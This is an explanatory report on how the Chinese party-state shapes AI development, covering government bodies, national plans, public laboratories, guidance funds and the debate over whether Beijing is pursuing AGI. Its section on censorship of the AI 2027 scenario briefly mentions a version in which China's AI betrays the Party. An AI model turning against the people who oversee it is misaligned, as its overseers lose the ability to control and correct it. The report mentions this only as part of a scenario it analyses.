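# State involvement in AI development in China, and what experts expect of it

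## What state involvement means and who decides AI policy in China

State involvement in AI development in China means the ways the Chinese Communist Party, and the government bodies it directs, shape how AI is researched, built and used there. Scholars often call the Party and these bodies the party-state, because the officials who run ministries are typically Party members and follow the line that Party leaders set. The government has had a national AI plan since 2017, which aims for China to lead the world by 2030. But private companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, Tencent and DeepSeek, build many of the country's best-known systems, and observers disagree about how far the state decides what those companies do. This disagreement matters for forecasts of a race between countries towards human-level AI, and for proposals for an agreement to restrain one, because both depend on assumptions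 about who in China would make the decisions.

### Six forms of involvement

A government can influence an AI developer in six ways. It can steer the developer by publishing goals and plans. It can fund the developer through grants, tax relief, loans or share purchases. It can supply other inputs, chiefly data and compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI models). It can also permit or forbid a product or an activity, buy what the developer makes, or command the developer to do a particular thing.

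Supply is perhaps the least familiar of these. In October 2026 the government opened China National Data Group, a state-owned company meant to develop the country's data resources and support its AI ambitions, according to China Daily's *New data group to boost digital economy, AI* (2026). The group handles the commercial side, while a separate agency, the National Data Administration, still writes policy, as The News International's *China establishes state-owned national data group to fuel AI and digital economy* explains.

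Other governments do many of the same things. *Unpacking the State-Private Nexus in China's AI Development Path*, by the law scholars Cheng and Lim (2025), cites American public funding for research that Apple and Google later used, and the minority stakes that Singapore's state investor, Temasek, holds in advanced industries.

A government has influence over a developer when the developer takes its wishes into account but can still decide otherwise, perhaps with consequences. It has control when it makes the decision itself. Plans, subsidies and contracts normally give influence, while commands give control. Permits fall between the two, because a regulator that can refuse a licence controls whether a product goes on sale but may have no say in what the company trains next. Saying that the state "controls" a company therefore means little without specifying which decision it controls, such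 as when to train, what to release or whom to appoint.

### When a project counts as state-led

The most exact test of government control over an AI project comes from *The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, Anderson-Samways and Delaney's report on a forecasting workshop. They needed a yes-or-no definition that people could attach probabilities to. They count a project as led by the US government only if the government decides whether and when to start and stop developing the model, and also acquires the final model so that it can decide whether and how to deploy it.

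A project can count as state-led even if the government has only formal authority to start and stop it. Officials need not choose the training data or be involved in daily decisions. The company may keep a copy of the model, provided the government can use its own copy as it sees fit. Ownership is irrelevant, so a private contractor, a government laboratory or a consortium of laboratories can carry out a state-led project.

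Suppose that a Chinese city owns 5% of an AI laboratory. The laboratory needs a licence before it can offer its chatbot to the public, and it sells an image-recognition system to the local police. The state is clearly permitting and buying. The city is also funding the laboratory if it bought new shares, but not if it bought out an earlier shareholder, because the laboratory then received nothing. There may be some steering, since a city official can press the city's plans on the founders, though the other owners can outvote the city. The state doesn't supply compute or data in this example, or command the laboratory to do anything.

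The project fails both parts of the test. The founders decide when to start and stop training, and the licence matters only at release. The police acquire an image-recognition system, not the laboratory's main model.

The laboratory could become state-led, even with the city still holding 5%, if the regulator gained the power to halt a training run and a new law required the laboratory to give the state a copy of any model with military uses. Anderson-Samways and Delaney discuss close American parallels to each change and find that neither would be enough alone, though a combination might be. Shareholdings are therefore a poor guide to this kind of control.

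The test needs some adjustment for China. The American version counts only federal agencies, Congress and the President as the government. A Chinese version has to include Party bodies, which set the country's priorities. It also needs a rule for whether a project that a city runs without Beijing's direction would count.

### Who acts for the party-state

The table lists the main bodies. It draws mostly on *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) and *Who should the U.S. Talk to in China on AI?*, a guide to the Chinese agencies by the policy researcher Matt Sheehan.

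| Body | Part in AI policy |
|---|---|
| Politburo and its Standing Committee | The Party's top leaders, who set national priorities |
| Central Science and Technology Commission | Party body that oversees the drive for self-reliance in science and technology |
| State Council | The cabinet, which issues national strategies and administrative regulations |
| National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC) | Economic planner; coordinates AI policy between ministries and leads AI Plus, the 2025 programme to spread AI through the economy |
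| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) | Industrial and commercial uses of AI |
| Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) | Research and development; also serves as the office of the Party's science commission |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Online content; leads on rules for recommendation algorithms and AI-generated material |
| Provincial and city governments | Subsidies, land, infrastructure, purchasing and pilot zones |

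The Politburo has held two collective study sessions on AI, in October 2018 and April 2025. No other frontier technology has come up twice, according to *「人工智能」主題 兩次進入中共中央政治局的集體學習議程*, an article from the Taiwanese news outlet UDN. At the 2025 session, Xi Jinping called for a nationwide mobilisation to master advanced chips and basic software, and also for an innovation system led by companies. Both calls recur at every level below the Politburo.

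The leadership created the newer Central Science and Technology Commission in March 2023 but did not at first disclose who ran it. Zheng, in *China reveals Ding Xuexiang as head of Communist Party science and technology*, reported that its head was Ding Xuexiang, an executive vice-premier and member of the Politburo Standing Committee. Ding has since spoken regularly on AI, and gave the keynote on self-reliance and international cooperation at a national summit in April 2026 (Xinhua, *Chinese vice premier stresses AI self-reliance, open cooperation*, 2026).

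Researchers disagree about how much these Party bodies decide. IGCC (2025), a University of California institute that studies global conflict, treats the commission as a sign that Xi has tightened his command of the whole science system. Qiao-Franco and van Beek think that Western analysts often misread the Party's role. They argue that neither Xi nor the Party seems to intervene in the specifics of AI policy, and that officials mostly respond to technical and economic problems as they arise. Both readings can be right, because IGCC is describing science and military technology as a whole, while Qiao-Franco and van Beek are mainly describing the drafting of AI rules. Evidence about the top leadership is limited for both readings, because the Party publishes little about how it reaches decisions.

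Below the top leadership, the lead agency on AI has changed over time. MOST coordinated the 2017 plan, and the CAC played only a marginal role, according to the Carnegie Endowment's history of Chinese AI policy (2025). The CAC took the lead once recommendation algorithms and generated text became political concerns. After ChatGPT appeared, the leadership assigned the NDRC to coordinate the ministries but never announced the arrangement, and Sheehan says it is unclear how well the coordination works. Agencies also issue documents jointly. In May 2026, the CAC, the NDRC and MIIT published opinions on AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on a user's behalf), according to the research firm Trivium China.

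### How a central document becomes local action

The State Council's strategy papers on AI contain broad goals and few instructions. Qiao-Franco and van Beek compare them to wish lists. Ministries have wide discretion over how to pursue these goals, which they turn into action plans, guidelines and regulations. Provinces and cities then write their own measures and find much of the money.

The documents that Cheng and Lim cite show one such path. The State Council issued the New Generation AI Development Plan in July 2017, and MIIT followed in December with a three-year action plan for the industry. In August 2019 MOST published guidelines for AI pilot zones, and that October it wrote to Shenzhen in support of a zone there. Shenzhen's legislature passed a regulation to promote the AI industry in September 2022, and the city's industry bureau issued an action plan in July 2024. By December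 2024 the city was offering up to 500 million yuan (about $69 million) a year for research and for training AI models. Each level made decisions that the level above had left open. MOST chose to use pilot zones, and Shenzhen decided how much to spend and on what.

Policy ideas also pass from the provinces to the central government. Guizhou, a poor inland province with a cool climate and plenty of hydropower, began to develop cloud computing in 2011. It later became a national pilot zone for big data, and by 2021 the central government had made it a hub in a national scheme to place data centres in western China.

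Chinese agencies disagree about how strictly to regulate AI because they have different responsibilities. The Ministry of Science and Technology and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology are responsible for technological progress and tend to favour loose rules, while the Cyberspace Administration of China, which is responsible for online content, tends to favour strict ones. According to Qiao-Franco and van Beek, public backlash against a use of AI usually strengthens the case for control, while foreign competition and weak growth strengthen the case for leniency. In 2025, they expected the two ministries to gain influence.

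City officials have reasons to depart from central government policy. Their superiors assess them on growth and technological upgrading as well as obedience, and a city with a prominent AI project is more likely to win pilot status and the freedoms that come with it. In 2022 Wuhan licensed Baidu to run driverless taxis on public roads, although China had no national law on who was liable for a crash. Baidu had more than 400 of the cars there by 2024. That year one of them hit a pedestrian, which drew new attention to safety and insurance. This competition between cities also wastes money. Cheng and Lim describe cities that built AI industrial parks in response to the same central directives and ended up with duplicated projects, half-used buildings and too few skilled people.

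### State-driven or mutually dependent?

Many accounts of Chinese AI describe a state-driven model, in which the leadership sets goals, companies carry them out, and surveillance and innovation reinforce each other. In a recent version from the Jamestown Foundation (2025), an American research institute, government bodies run programmes and set standards, while firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance are expected to apply breakthroughs at scale. State media sometimes encourage this view. *China advances global AI governance on all fronts* (Chen and Gu, 2026), an article in the Party-run Global Times, presents Kimi K3, a model from the private company Moonshot AI, as one member of a "China team".

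Cheng and Lim find some truth in this but think it leaves out most of the bargaining. They study the state as an investor, a regulator and a buyer, and their main sample is the 15 companies that the government named AI "national champions" between 2017 and 2019. By their count, state bodies held an average of 6.17% of the shares as of December 2024. (Their text names three companies with state shareholders, but the average is correct only with all five listed in their table.) The state also has influence through other channels, including board seats, small shareholdings with special rights, and the political posts that founders hold, but managers run the companies from day to day.

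In this account, the state and companies depend on each other. Cities need successful companies, and companies can choose between cities. Companies also help write the rules that bind them. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, used his seat in a national advisory body to propose policies for driverless cars, and SenseTime, which makes facial-recognition software, sits on the bodies that draft national AI standards. But companies that rely on public contracts suffer when the state stops paying. SenseTime's revenue fell by 10.6% in 2023 as its income from city projects shrank and public customers left bills unpaid.

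The account is convincing on shareholdings and local bargaining, but less convincing when it argues that the system is "not necessarily autocratic". Cheng and Lim base part of that argument on procurement contracts. One, for example, required the company Yitu to give a railway police bureau all the custom source code for a face-recognition system, keep no copy, and delete the police's data. They read the terms as proof that companies do not get free use of government data. That is a fair reading of the written terms, though they acknowledge that undisclosed deals may exist. But such strict terms also show that the police bureau had more bargaining power than the company.

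The sample is also limited because the government chose these companies before the boom in large language models. It includes neither DeepSeek nor Moonshot, and a shareholding pattern among older surveillance, internet and electronics firms may not apply to these newer companies. Most of the evidence also concerns ordinary times, so it does not show whether a company that can get cities to compete over subsidies could refuse an order from the Politburo.

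### What "near human-level AI" means

Whether such an order would come is a question about a future in which AI reaches human level, which surveys have defined differently. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), a survey of 352 machine-learning researchers, defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". An earlier survey had used a lower threshold, a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person.

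Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a looser term for AI with human-level ability across most kinds of mental work, and writers define it differently. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) requires AI to match or exceed people in all cognitive areas, but sets no requirement for physical labour or cost. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom Anderson-Samways and Delaney cite, uses AGI for a system that could make a decade of human progress in AI algorithms in less than a year. A system could meet that definition even if robots were still poor at physical tasks.

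Small changes in wording can change forecasts a lot. In 2016, Grace and colleagues surveyed people about when machines could do every task, and the combined forecast gave a 50% chance within 45 years. When they asked a subset of respondents about every occupation, which is logically much the same thing, the figure was 122 years. The survey is too old to use as a current forecast, but the gap is still a good reason to word such questions carefully.

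"Near HLMI" is also ambiguous. One respondent may take it to mean a date, say five years before HLMI arrives, when the leadership might not yet have noticed anything unusual. Another may take it to mean a level of ability, with AI already doing most office work and the army long since involved. A third may take it to mean the moment when the Politburo starts to believe that HLMI is close, which could happen early, late or never. These respondents could give very different probabilities that the Chinese state takes control, even if they agreed entirely about Chinese politics.

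Anderson-Samways and Delaney dealt with the problem by dropping HLMI, AGI and several other terms they judged too vague for forecasting. They asked instead about a system that makes leading teams' research on AI algorithms go ten times faster. In principle, judges could test this by blindly comparing what some teams produce in ten weeks without modern AI with what others produce in one week with the new system. A survey question about China would need a similarly testable condition, and would also have to specify which decisions the party-state must control for the answer to be yes.

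## National plans, public laboratories and the question of human-level AI

Steering is the mildest of the six forms of state involvement, and the Chinese government does it mainly by publishing plans. The main AI plans are the State Council's plan of 2017, the AI Plus programme of August 2025 and the 15th Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030. The plans set ambitious goals but leave companies a good deal of freedom, and most of their detail concerns the use of AI in industry and public services. Observers therefore disagree about whether Beijing is also trying to build AGI.

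### What the plans contain

The State Council's New Generation AI Development Plan of July 2017 set goals for China to keep pace with the world's most advanced AI by 2020, make a significant breakthrough in basic theory by 2025 and generally lead the world by 2030, according to China Justice Observer's *Development Plan for the New-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2017). Triolo and Goodrich (2018) point out in *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* that China's technology giants had put a lot of time and money into AI well before the government set any targets.

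DataGovHub's *China AI Strategy* lists the plan's four basic principles, two of which are hard to reconcile. The state is supposed to use its power to concentrate resources on major AI projects, but the market is also supposed to dominate, with the government limited to planning, policy support, security, regulation and ethics.

To carry out the plan, the Ministry of Science and Technology made individual companies responsible for particular uses of AI. In November 2017 it assigned driverless cars to Baidu, city management to Alibaba, medical imaging to Tencent and speech to the voice-recognition company iFlytek. It added SenseTime in 2018 and ten more companies in 2019. These are the 15 national champions that Cheng and Lim studied. Commentators often call them the national AI team, although they had no joint project. The ministry expected each company to run an open platform in its own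 field for smaller firms to use, and none of the fields was general-purpose AI.

The State Council's guidelines for AI Plus aim for more than 70% uptake of new smart devices and AI agents by 2027, and more than 90% by 2030. In July 2026, The Nation (Thailand)'s *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan* (2026) reported that AI adoption in major Chinese industries had already passed 80%. This figure doesn't show whether China has met its 2027 target, because it covers industries rather than devices and agents. It also comes without a definition of adoption, so it might include both a steelworks that uses a chatbot to draft letters and one that runs its furnaces with AI.

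China's legislature approved the 15th Five-Year Plan on 12 March 2026, according to Xinhua's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan*. In DigiChina's *Forum* (2026), a collection of expert comments, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute counts 52 mentions of AI in the plan, compared with six in the previous one. In EUCLERA's English translation, *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, one chapter covers the inputs to AI (computing power, algorithms and data). Another expands AI Plus across science, industry, consumer goods, public welfare, government and international cooperation, with specific examples including crop breeding, forecasts of solar and wind output, AI-assisted teachers and diagnosis in local clinics. A third covers regulation, including algorithm registration and security assessments. The plan does not repeat the AI Plus percentages.

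### How a plan binds anyone

Chinese plans mostly bind officials. In the notice at the front of *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), China's State Council instructs provincial governments, ministries and institutions under direct central control to implement the plan carefully. The notice is not addressed to private companies.

The 15th Five-Year Plan gives officials much firmer duties on some subjects than on AI. Eight of its 20 national headline indicators are binding, including grain capacity, forest cover and average years of schooling, and the government promises to divide up and assign responsibility for meeting them. The other 12 are "anticipatory", and for anticipatory goals in industry the government promises only to create favourable policies and laws. No headline indicator measures AI directly. The nearest is an anticipatory one, the core digital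 industries' share of GDP, which should rise from 10.5% in 2024 to 12.5% in 2030.

The plan still gives local officials reasons to pay attention to AI. Provinces must submit their own development plans to the central planners, who check that they fit the national one. Every region and department must report its progress in its work reports to the Party's Central Committee. Central government money goes first to the major tasks and projects in the plan, and the largest projects also get guaranteed land and faster approvals. A line in the plan can therefore greatly help a city that wants a data centre, even though it doesn't require companies to do anything. Paul Triolo, another contributor to the DigiChina forum, thinks five-year plans long ago became high-level guidance rather than plans in the old sense.

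The new plan mostly offers companies opportunities. The government promises leading firms more say in national technology decisions and, on state projects, more freedom to choose the technical approach, pick their partners and distribute the funds. Ben Murphy, who manages translations at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reads this as a tacit admission of failure. The previous plan also aimed to make companies the main force in innovation, and he takes the greater emphasis this time as a sign that the problem is getting worse. He also notes that the plan leaves much open. For example, it offers companies more scientific data from state-funded projects but includes no rule for deciding which companies get it.

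### What the public laboratories do

The problem, according to Murphy, is that China gets a much larger share of its scientific breakthroughs than America does from state-run universities and institutes, whose researchers often have little contact with the market. The new plan gives national laboratories the lead on major state research projects. It also groups leading technology companies with these laboratories as part of the country's "strategic science and technology forces", so the boundary between public and private research is not sharp.

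The best-known AI laboratories work on a wide range of problems. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) built some of China's first very large language models, the Wu Dao series, in 2021. According to Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, BAAI now expects progress to come from world models, which predict how a physical scene will change when something acts on it. Shanghai AI Laboratory publishes a family of open-weight models called Intern. Its director, Zhou Bowen, wants to combine general models with specialised ones, and sees interaction with the physical world as the final stage on the way to AGI. Researchers at the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence want robots to learn values from human examples.

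The Shanghai Innovation Institute, another state-backed laboratory, has worked on AI that helps improve itself. In September 2025 it described a system that records how AI agents use tools in real tasks and feeds the records back into the model's training. The institute also claimed that the system discovered more than 100 new neural network designs in two days.

This output is hard to compare with that of private developers because the two groups mostly have different aims. Companies are clearly ahead in the general-purpose models that people use. The developers that Qian treats as China's frontier, such as DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu), are companies rather than state laboratories. The public laboratories have contributed more to basic research and to approaches that may take years to produce results. Their work is also harder to judge, since a hundred new network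 designs may be worth very little until someone trains the best of them at scale. MiniMax's claim in February 2026 that AI was writing 80% of its new code is also the developer's own figure, but it at least concerns a working business.

Some of the best results have come from companies and state laboratories working together. In 2021 Baidu and Pengcheng Laboratory, a state laboratory in Shenzhen, launched a language model with 260 billion parameters that had leading scores on 60 language tasks. Other state research is hidden from outsiders. Qiyuan Laboratory in Beijing, led by a major general in the Chinese army, has been recruiting for research on brain-computer interfaces, and China Brief's *Strategic Snapshot* (2025) notes that most of its employees don't appear to list their jobs on recruitment sites. A comparison based on published models would miss such a laboratory's work.

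### One Chinese term with two meanings

Much of the dispute over the Chinese government's aims is about how to interpret the phrase *tongyong rengong zhineng*. It is the standard Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", which may be far below human level.

The most detailed survey of Chinese research on general AI is *China's Advanced AI Research*, by Hannas, Chang and colleagues, which CSET published in 2022. They used Chinese-language sources to identify organisations working towards general AI and described the work of about 30 of them. They chose organisations for their professional standing, achievements, publications and stated intentions, and looked at machine learning, AI modelled on the brain, and brain-computer interfaces. They concluded that Chinese institutions were pursuing general AI by several routes at once.

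But in the hundreds of Chinese documents they examined, Hannas and colleagues deliberately took "general AI" to mean AI that is more broadly capable, whether it is less able than people, equal to them or better. They cite OpenAI's GPT-3, a language model from 2020, as an example of the move from narrow to wide uses. By that standard, any government that supports language models is pursuing general AI. The survey is good evidence of how broad Chinese research was before ChatGPT, but it can't show that the leadership wanted machines to match human beings.

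Hannas and colleagues also draw a bolder conclusion from the 2017 plan, which set out to build a "first-mover advantage" in AI. They take the phrase to imply a lead that keeps growing, because AI may learn to produce better versions of itself. But governments want to be first in plenty of ordinary industries, so officials who had never heard of self-improving AI could have chosen the same phrase.

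The wording of the 15th Five-Year Plan is stronger evidence. Trivium China's *15th Five-Year Plan puts AI at center of digital economy agenda* (2026) calls it the first consequential national policy document to mention AGI. In EUCLERA's translation, the government will encourage work on AI agents, robots and other technologies "while actively exploring pathways towards general AI". According to the newsletter High Capacity, the few official texts that use the term seem to mean general-purpose AI. Qian accepts this reading of the 2017 plan but not of the new one, because the new plan's next sentence uses a different term for general-purpose large models. If the two terms meant the same thing, the drafters would have had no reason to list them separately.

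Qian's argument rules out the weakest reading, in which general AI is just another name for chatbots, but it doesn't establish that the term means human-level AI. The drafters would also have listed general AI separately from large language models if they only had in mind a more versatile system, able to control a robot as well as write text. The choice of verb also suggests caution, since the government promises to "develop" AI chips but only to "explore" pathways to general AI. In a passage on brain science, the government makes a firmer promise, to build a "brain-inspired general intelligence system", but it doesn't specify how capable the system should be.

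### The case that Beijing is aiming at AGI

"Aiming at AGI" can mean anything from paying for some exploratory research to believing that AGI is a few years away and racing to build it first. There is good evidence that China is at least paying for exploratory research. Forecasts of a race depend on the stronger claim that Beijing thinks AGI is close and is racing to build it, but most of the evidence for that could also be true if Beijing had no such plan.

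ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question*, a staged debate from early 2025 between a believer and a sceptic, collects many of the arguments about whether China's central government is interested in AGI. The believer notes that Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong have all announced AGI policies, which pool computing power and data for research on large models. But cities competing for pilot status might well announce the same policies even if the central government had no interest in AGI. The details of the policies are slightly better evidence. Some of the research they support, on brain-inspired AI and causal reasoning, has no obvious short-term use, which fits a real interest in AGI. But most of the applications they list are in areas such as healthcare, urban management and driverless cars.

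Statements from the leadership are more direct. In the spring of 2023 the Politburo stressed the development of AGI, or of general-purpose AI, depending on the translation. The leadership may have decided to pursue human-level AI, or it may just have been reacting to ChatGPT. Party newspapers often explain what Politburo statements mean, and a couple of months later an article in the People's Daily used the phrase to distinguish AI that can do many tasks from AI that can do only one. This makes the second explanation more likely.

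The believer also quotes Gao Wen, the head of Pengcheng Laboratory, who once briefed Xi Jinping on AI. Gao wrote in February 2025 that the world was moving from weak to strong AI, and called AI a commanding height in the competition between great powers. His views matter because leaders have listened to him. But his laboratory benefits when leaders take AI seriously, so he would have reason to write this whatever they had decided.

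The best evidence of such influence comes from the Politburo's study session of April 2025. Zheng Nanning, a professor who thinks AGI has to cope with physical surroundings and society as well as data, briefed the members. Qian notes that several phrases in the 2026 plan closely match how Chinese AI scientists had already described the path to AGI. Zhou Bowen, for example, was talking about combining general and specialised models in 2024. So scientists who want AGI can reach the top leadership, and some of their language ends up in policy. It's much less clear that policy reflects their beliefs, since ministries had practical reasons to want both general and specialised models, and High Capacity points out that Xi did not mention AGI at the session.

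Company founders speak much more plainly about AGI than officials do. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng has said his company's destination is AGI, and Alibaba's chief executive has called AGI its ultimate goal. These statements show that some Chinese companies want to build AGI, but founders could say the same things whether the government was enthusiastic, indifferent or mildly sceptical.

### The case that it is not

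Sceptics mainly argue that the government cares about practical uses of AI. AI Plus does not directly mention AGI. After the Politburo's 2023 statement, the industry ministry did include AGI in a funding round, but alongside the metaverse and humanoid robots. The projects it described were for data centres with just 1,024 graphics processors by 2025, while American companies were already building clusters of about 100,000. This makes it unlikely that Beijing was racing towards AGI at the time.

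However, an emphasis on practical uses isn't strong evidence that a government doubts AGI will come soon. A government that expected it soon would still want better factories and hospitals in the meantime. Many Chinese researchers also believe that AI can reach human level only by acting in the physical world and learning from the results, so they want to give models bodies and retrain them on what happens when they try things. On this view, factory robots are part of the research. Qian doubts that officials see it that way, and thinks they probably support robotics because China's workforce is shrinking. But a robotics programme would look much the same whether its sponsors wanted more workers or human-level AI.

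Researchers also have reasons to avoid talking about AGI. According to Qian, state-backed laboratories interpret AI Plus creatively to justify work that is really about AGI. The Shanghai Innovation Institute presented its self-improving system in terms of agents and AI Plus targets, although an American laboratory might well have called the same work a step towards self-improving AI. The lack of AGI talk in a Chinese document is therefore weak evidence of what the laboratories are building. It is better evidence of the views of the officials they have to persuade, since researchers would have less need to present their work this way if the leadership already wanted AGI.

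Sceptics also argue that China has no central AGI project. A government programme that began with the 2017 plan spent only about $300 million and funded dozens of small research projects. This is strong evidence against a state-led project, though outsiders would find it hard to rule out a secret one. It is weaker evidence against the view that Beijing wants AGI, because a government could want AGI and decide that private companies were more likely to build it. American laboratories, for example, have been racing towards AGI without a central government project.

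Budgets are even weaker evidence. ChinaTalk compares Alibaba's promise to spend about $52 billion over three years, or $17.5 billion a year, with 2024 spending by the American companies Amazon ($77.8 billion), Microsoft ($75.6 billion) and Google ($52.6 billion). These figures are now old, and they mainly reflect what the companies could afford and what chips they could buy. American export controls would have limited Chinese spending even if everyone in Beijing had believed in AGI. State banks have also promised large sums, but that money is for everything from chips to new materials.

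China's use of the chips it had is more revealing. By one estimate that the sceptic cites, the country added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000. But they were scattered across many small data centres, many of them partly idle. Leaders who expected human-level AI within a few years would have had a strong reason to bring those chips together, and a shortage of chips can't explain why China's leaders didn't. They may have wanted to and been blocked by local governments and companies, but there is little sign that they tried.

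ChinaTalk concluded that the sceptic had the stronger case, especially on government policy, but that this could change if the state began to centralise resources and alter its tone. The 2026 plan goes a small way in that direction, with feasibility studies for "ultra-large-scale" computing clusters and tighter national scheduling of computing power. But a government that only wanted to reduce waste would do both, and the plan also promises, in the same passage, cheaper computing for small and medium-sized companies, which would spread chips more widely. In DigiChina's forum, Chorzempa and Triolo both say the government gives AI a far more central place than it did in its 2021 plan. This is compatible with Qian's description of Beijing as "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", meaning interested in AGI but not convinced that it is close. That description seems about right on the public evidence,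 although the top leaders' private beliefs could be different.

### What censorship of *AI 2027* can show

Some analysts have tried to infer those beliefs from what Chinese censors allow. In April 2025 a group of American forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI surpasses humans within a few years. In it, China starts to take AGI seriously in mid-2026 and consolidates its research around one company, DeepCent. Chinese spies steal an American model, and in one version China's AI betrays the Party.

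*Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report* examines nine Chinese articles, videos and discussions, nearly all from the first few days after the report came out. Many left out the rivalry between China and the United States. An article on two mainstream sites, Sina Finance and The Paper, gave a timeline with every reference to China removed. A Chinese video channel posted only the first four sections of a long interview with two of the forecasters, omitting a later section on the race with China. But the report's original website remained accessible in China, and users openly argued about the rivalry in a discussion on the question-and-answer site Zhihu that had more than 155,000 views. One blogger covered the whole plot, including Taiwan, labelling it science fiction.

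The analysis attributes most of the cuts to self-censorship and proposes watching for changes in censorship. If Beijing began treating AGI as a national security matter, its censors might block foreign forecasts more consistently, narrow the range of acceptable opinion and promote an official line. If such forecasts continued to circulate freely, AGI would probably not yet be a security priority.

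This is reasonable to monitor, but very little can be learned from the first set of results. Chinese editors would cut stories about spying and the downfall of the Party whatever the leadership thought of AGI. Censors care most about material that could bring people together in protest, and most of these posts had tiny audiences, so they would probably have left the website alone either way. A government that was secretly racing would also have had good reason not to draw attention to the subject by banning the site. The analysis itself warns against reading too much into a single doctored article, and a useful test would need the same kind of evidence from several points in time.

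### What Xi said in 2026

In January 2026 Xi told ministers that AI was an "epoch-making" change, likened it to the industrial revolution and urged a "whole-of-nation" approach to the bottlenecks in Chinese technology, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026). The phrase "whole-of-nation" recalls the state-led projects that gave China nuclear weapons and satellites. But he also compared AI with quantum computing and biotechnology, warned provinces against reckless spending and told officials to adapt AI to local conditions rather than impose it uniformly. He seems to regard AI as one of the most important technologies of his time, but he doesn't sound as if he expects it to overtake human beings soon.

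Xi came closer to the subject in July, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, when he asked how people can get along with "thinking machines", as ECNS's *Xi says AI presents opportunities, governance challenges* (2026) reports. He also said that AI must always remain under human control, according to ECNS's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026), and compared it to a powerful horse that needs a rider. These remarks show that the idea of very capable, independent AI has reached the top leadership, or at least its speechwriters. They are much weaker evidence about whether China is trying to build it, because Xi was speaking to an international audience and would have wanted to appear responsible whether or not China was racing to build it. The rest of the speech promoted open-source AI, a central role for the United Nations and help for poorer countries.

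Xi's January remarks are the better guide to policy because he was addressing the officials who carry it out. His reported practical instructions were about bottlenecks, waste and local conditions, and included no deadline or budget for human-level AI.

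## State money, state shareholdings and computing power

Chinese officials use money to encourage companies to follow their plans. They mostly provide it by buying shares, usually through a chain of investment funds, and cities add grants and cheap computing time. This gives officials a good deal of influence over where AI companies set up and which products they pursue, but rarely any control over what the companies train or release.

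| Channel | Who decides | What the company gets | What the state can ask for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance funds | Officials choose the industries; fund managers usually choose the companies | Money for shares | Local investment, and often a buy-back if the company misses a target |
| Big Fund (chips) and national AI fund | State-backed managers | Money for shares | A shareholder's ordinary rights, plus any agreed terms |
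| Local grants and computing vouchers | City governments | Cash or cheaper computing time | Whatever conditions the city sets for applicants |
| National computing network | Central planners, working with data centres | Access to pooled computing power | Potentially, a say in who uses scarce chips |
| Special management shares | The state body that holds the share | Little money | A board seat or a veto over listed decisions |

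### How guidance funds work

A guidance fund is an investment fund that a government body sets up to draw other investors' money into industries it has chosen. By the end of 2024, China had 2,178 of them, with 7.7 trillion yuan ($1.1 trillion) in committed capital, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. Most of this money is not for AI. The total counts what investors have promised rather than what they have paid in, and includes infrastructure partnerships. Excluding those partnerships, investors had committed 6.44 trillion yuan, against a target of 10.39 trillion.

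National guidance funds rarely choose companies themselves. In 2025, the planning agency (the NDRC) and the Ministry of Finance launched a 100 billion yuan ($14 billion) national venture capital fund. It invests in three regional funds, covering the areas around Beijing, Shanghai and the Pearl River Delta. The regional funds invest in smaller funds, typically run by private venture capital firms, and these smaller funds buy shares in companies. According to Nover's *China announces a state-backed AI fund*, the head of the NDRC said the scheme would bring in $138 billion over 20 years from local governments and private firms.

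Officials can still intervene in a fund's choice of companies. Beraja, Peng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Government as Venture Capitalists in AI* that a government agency typically acts as the fund's general partner, which makes the investment decisions, and so keeps a veto. Wang notes that even where the government is only an outside investor, it may require managers to clear every decision with it, or pick the companies itself. Neither arrangement gives officials a veto over what the companies do after the fund invests.

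The other investors in a guidance fund are called "social capital", but many of them are state-owned enterprises or state banks rather than private investors. A fund can therefore consist largely of state money even if its advertised government contribution is small.

When a company takes a city's money, local officials commonly require it to bring some capital back to the local economy, for example by opening a factory or an office there. This is known as reinvestment. The company may then have to spend money on visible local projects instead of on longer-term work.

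More than 80% of Chinese venture and private-equity deals include a redemption clause, which obliges the company to buy back the investor's shares, with interest, if it misses a target such as listing on a stock exchange by a set date. Both state and private investors use these clauses. In about two-thirds of cases the founder is personally liable. Some funds have pursued founders' personal assets, and founders who cannot pay can end up on a national blacklist of debtors.

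Guidance funds nominally invest for 15 to 20 years, but Wang argues that companies face pressure for results within three to five. Local officials change posts about that often and want visible results before they leave. The short timeline suits a robot maker with a product nearly ready for sale much better than a laboratory whose research may earn nothing for a decade.

### The Big Fund and the national AI fund

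The government's main fund for chips is the China Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund. It raised 138.7 billion yuan in its first phase, which began in 2014, then 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024, for a total of almost $100 billion. The Ministry of Finance and the China Development Bank, a state bank, supplied most of the original money. The third phase has 19 state backers, including six large state-owned banks, according to zhangxinyue (2025) on the technology news site TMTPost.

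The Big Fund buys shares in chipmakers, such as SMIC and the memory maker YMTC, and in companies that supply their equipment. AI developers benefit indirectly if the investments lead to better Chinese chips. The fund's record is mixed. The Wire China's *Are government stakes the key to AI sovereignty* acknowledges that the state's earlier chip funds suffered from corruption and waste, but argues that critics overlook later changes in how the government manages innovation.

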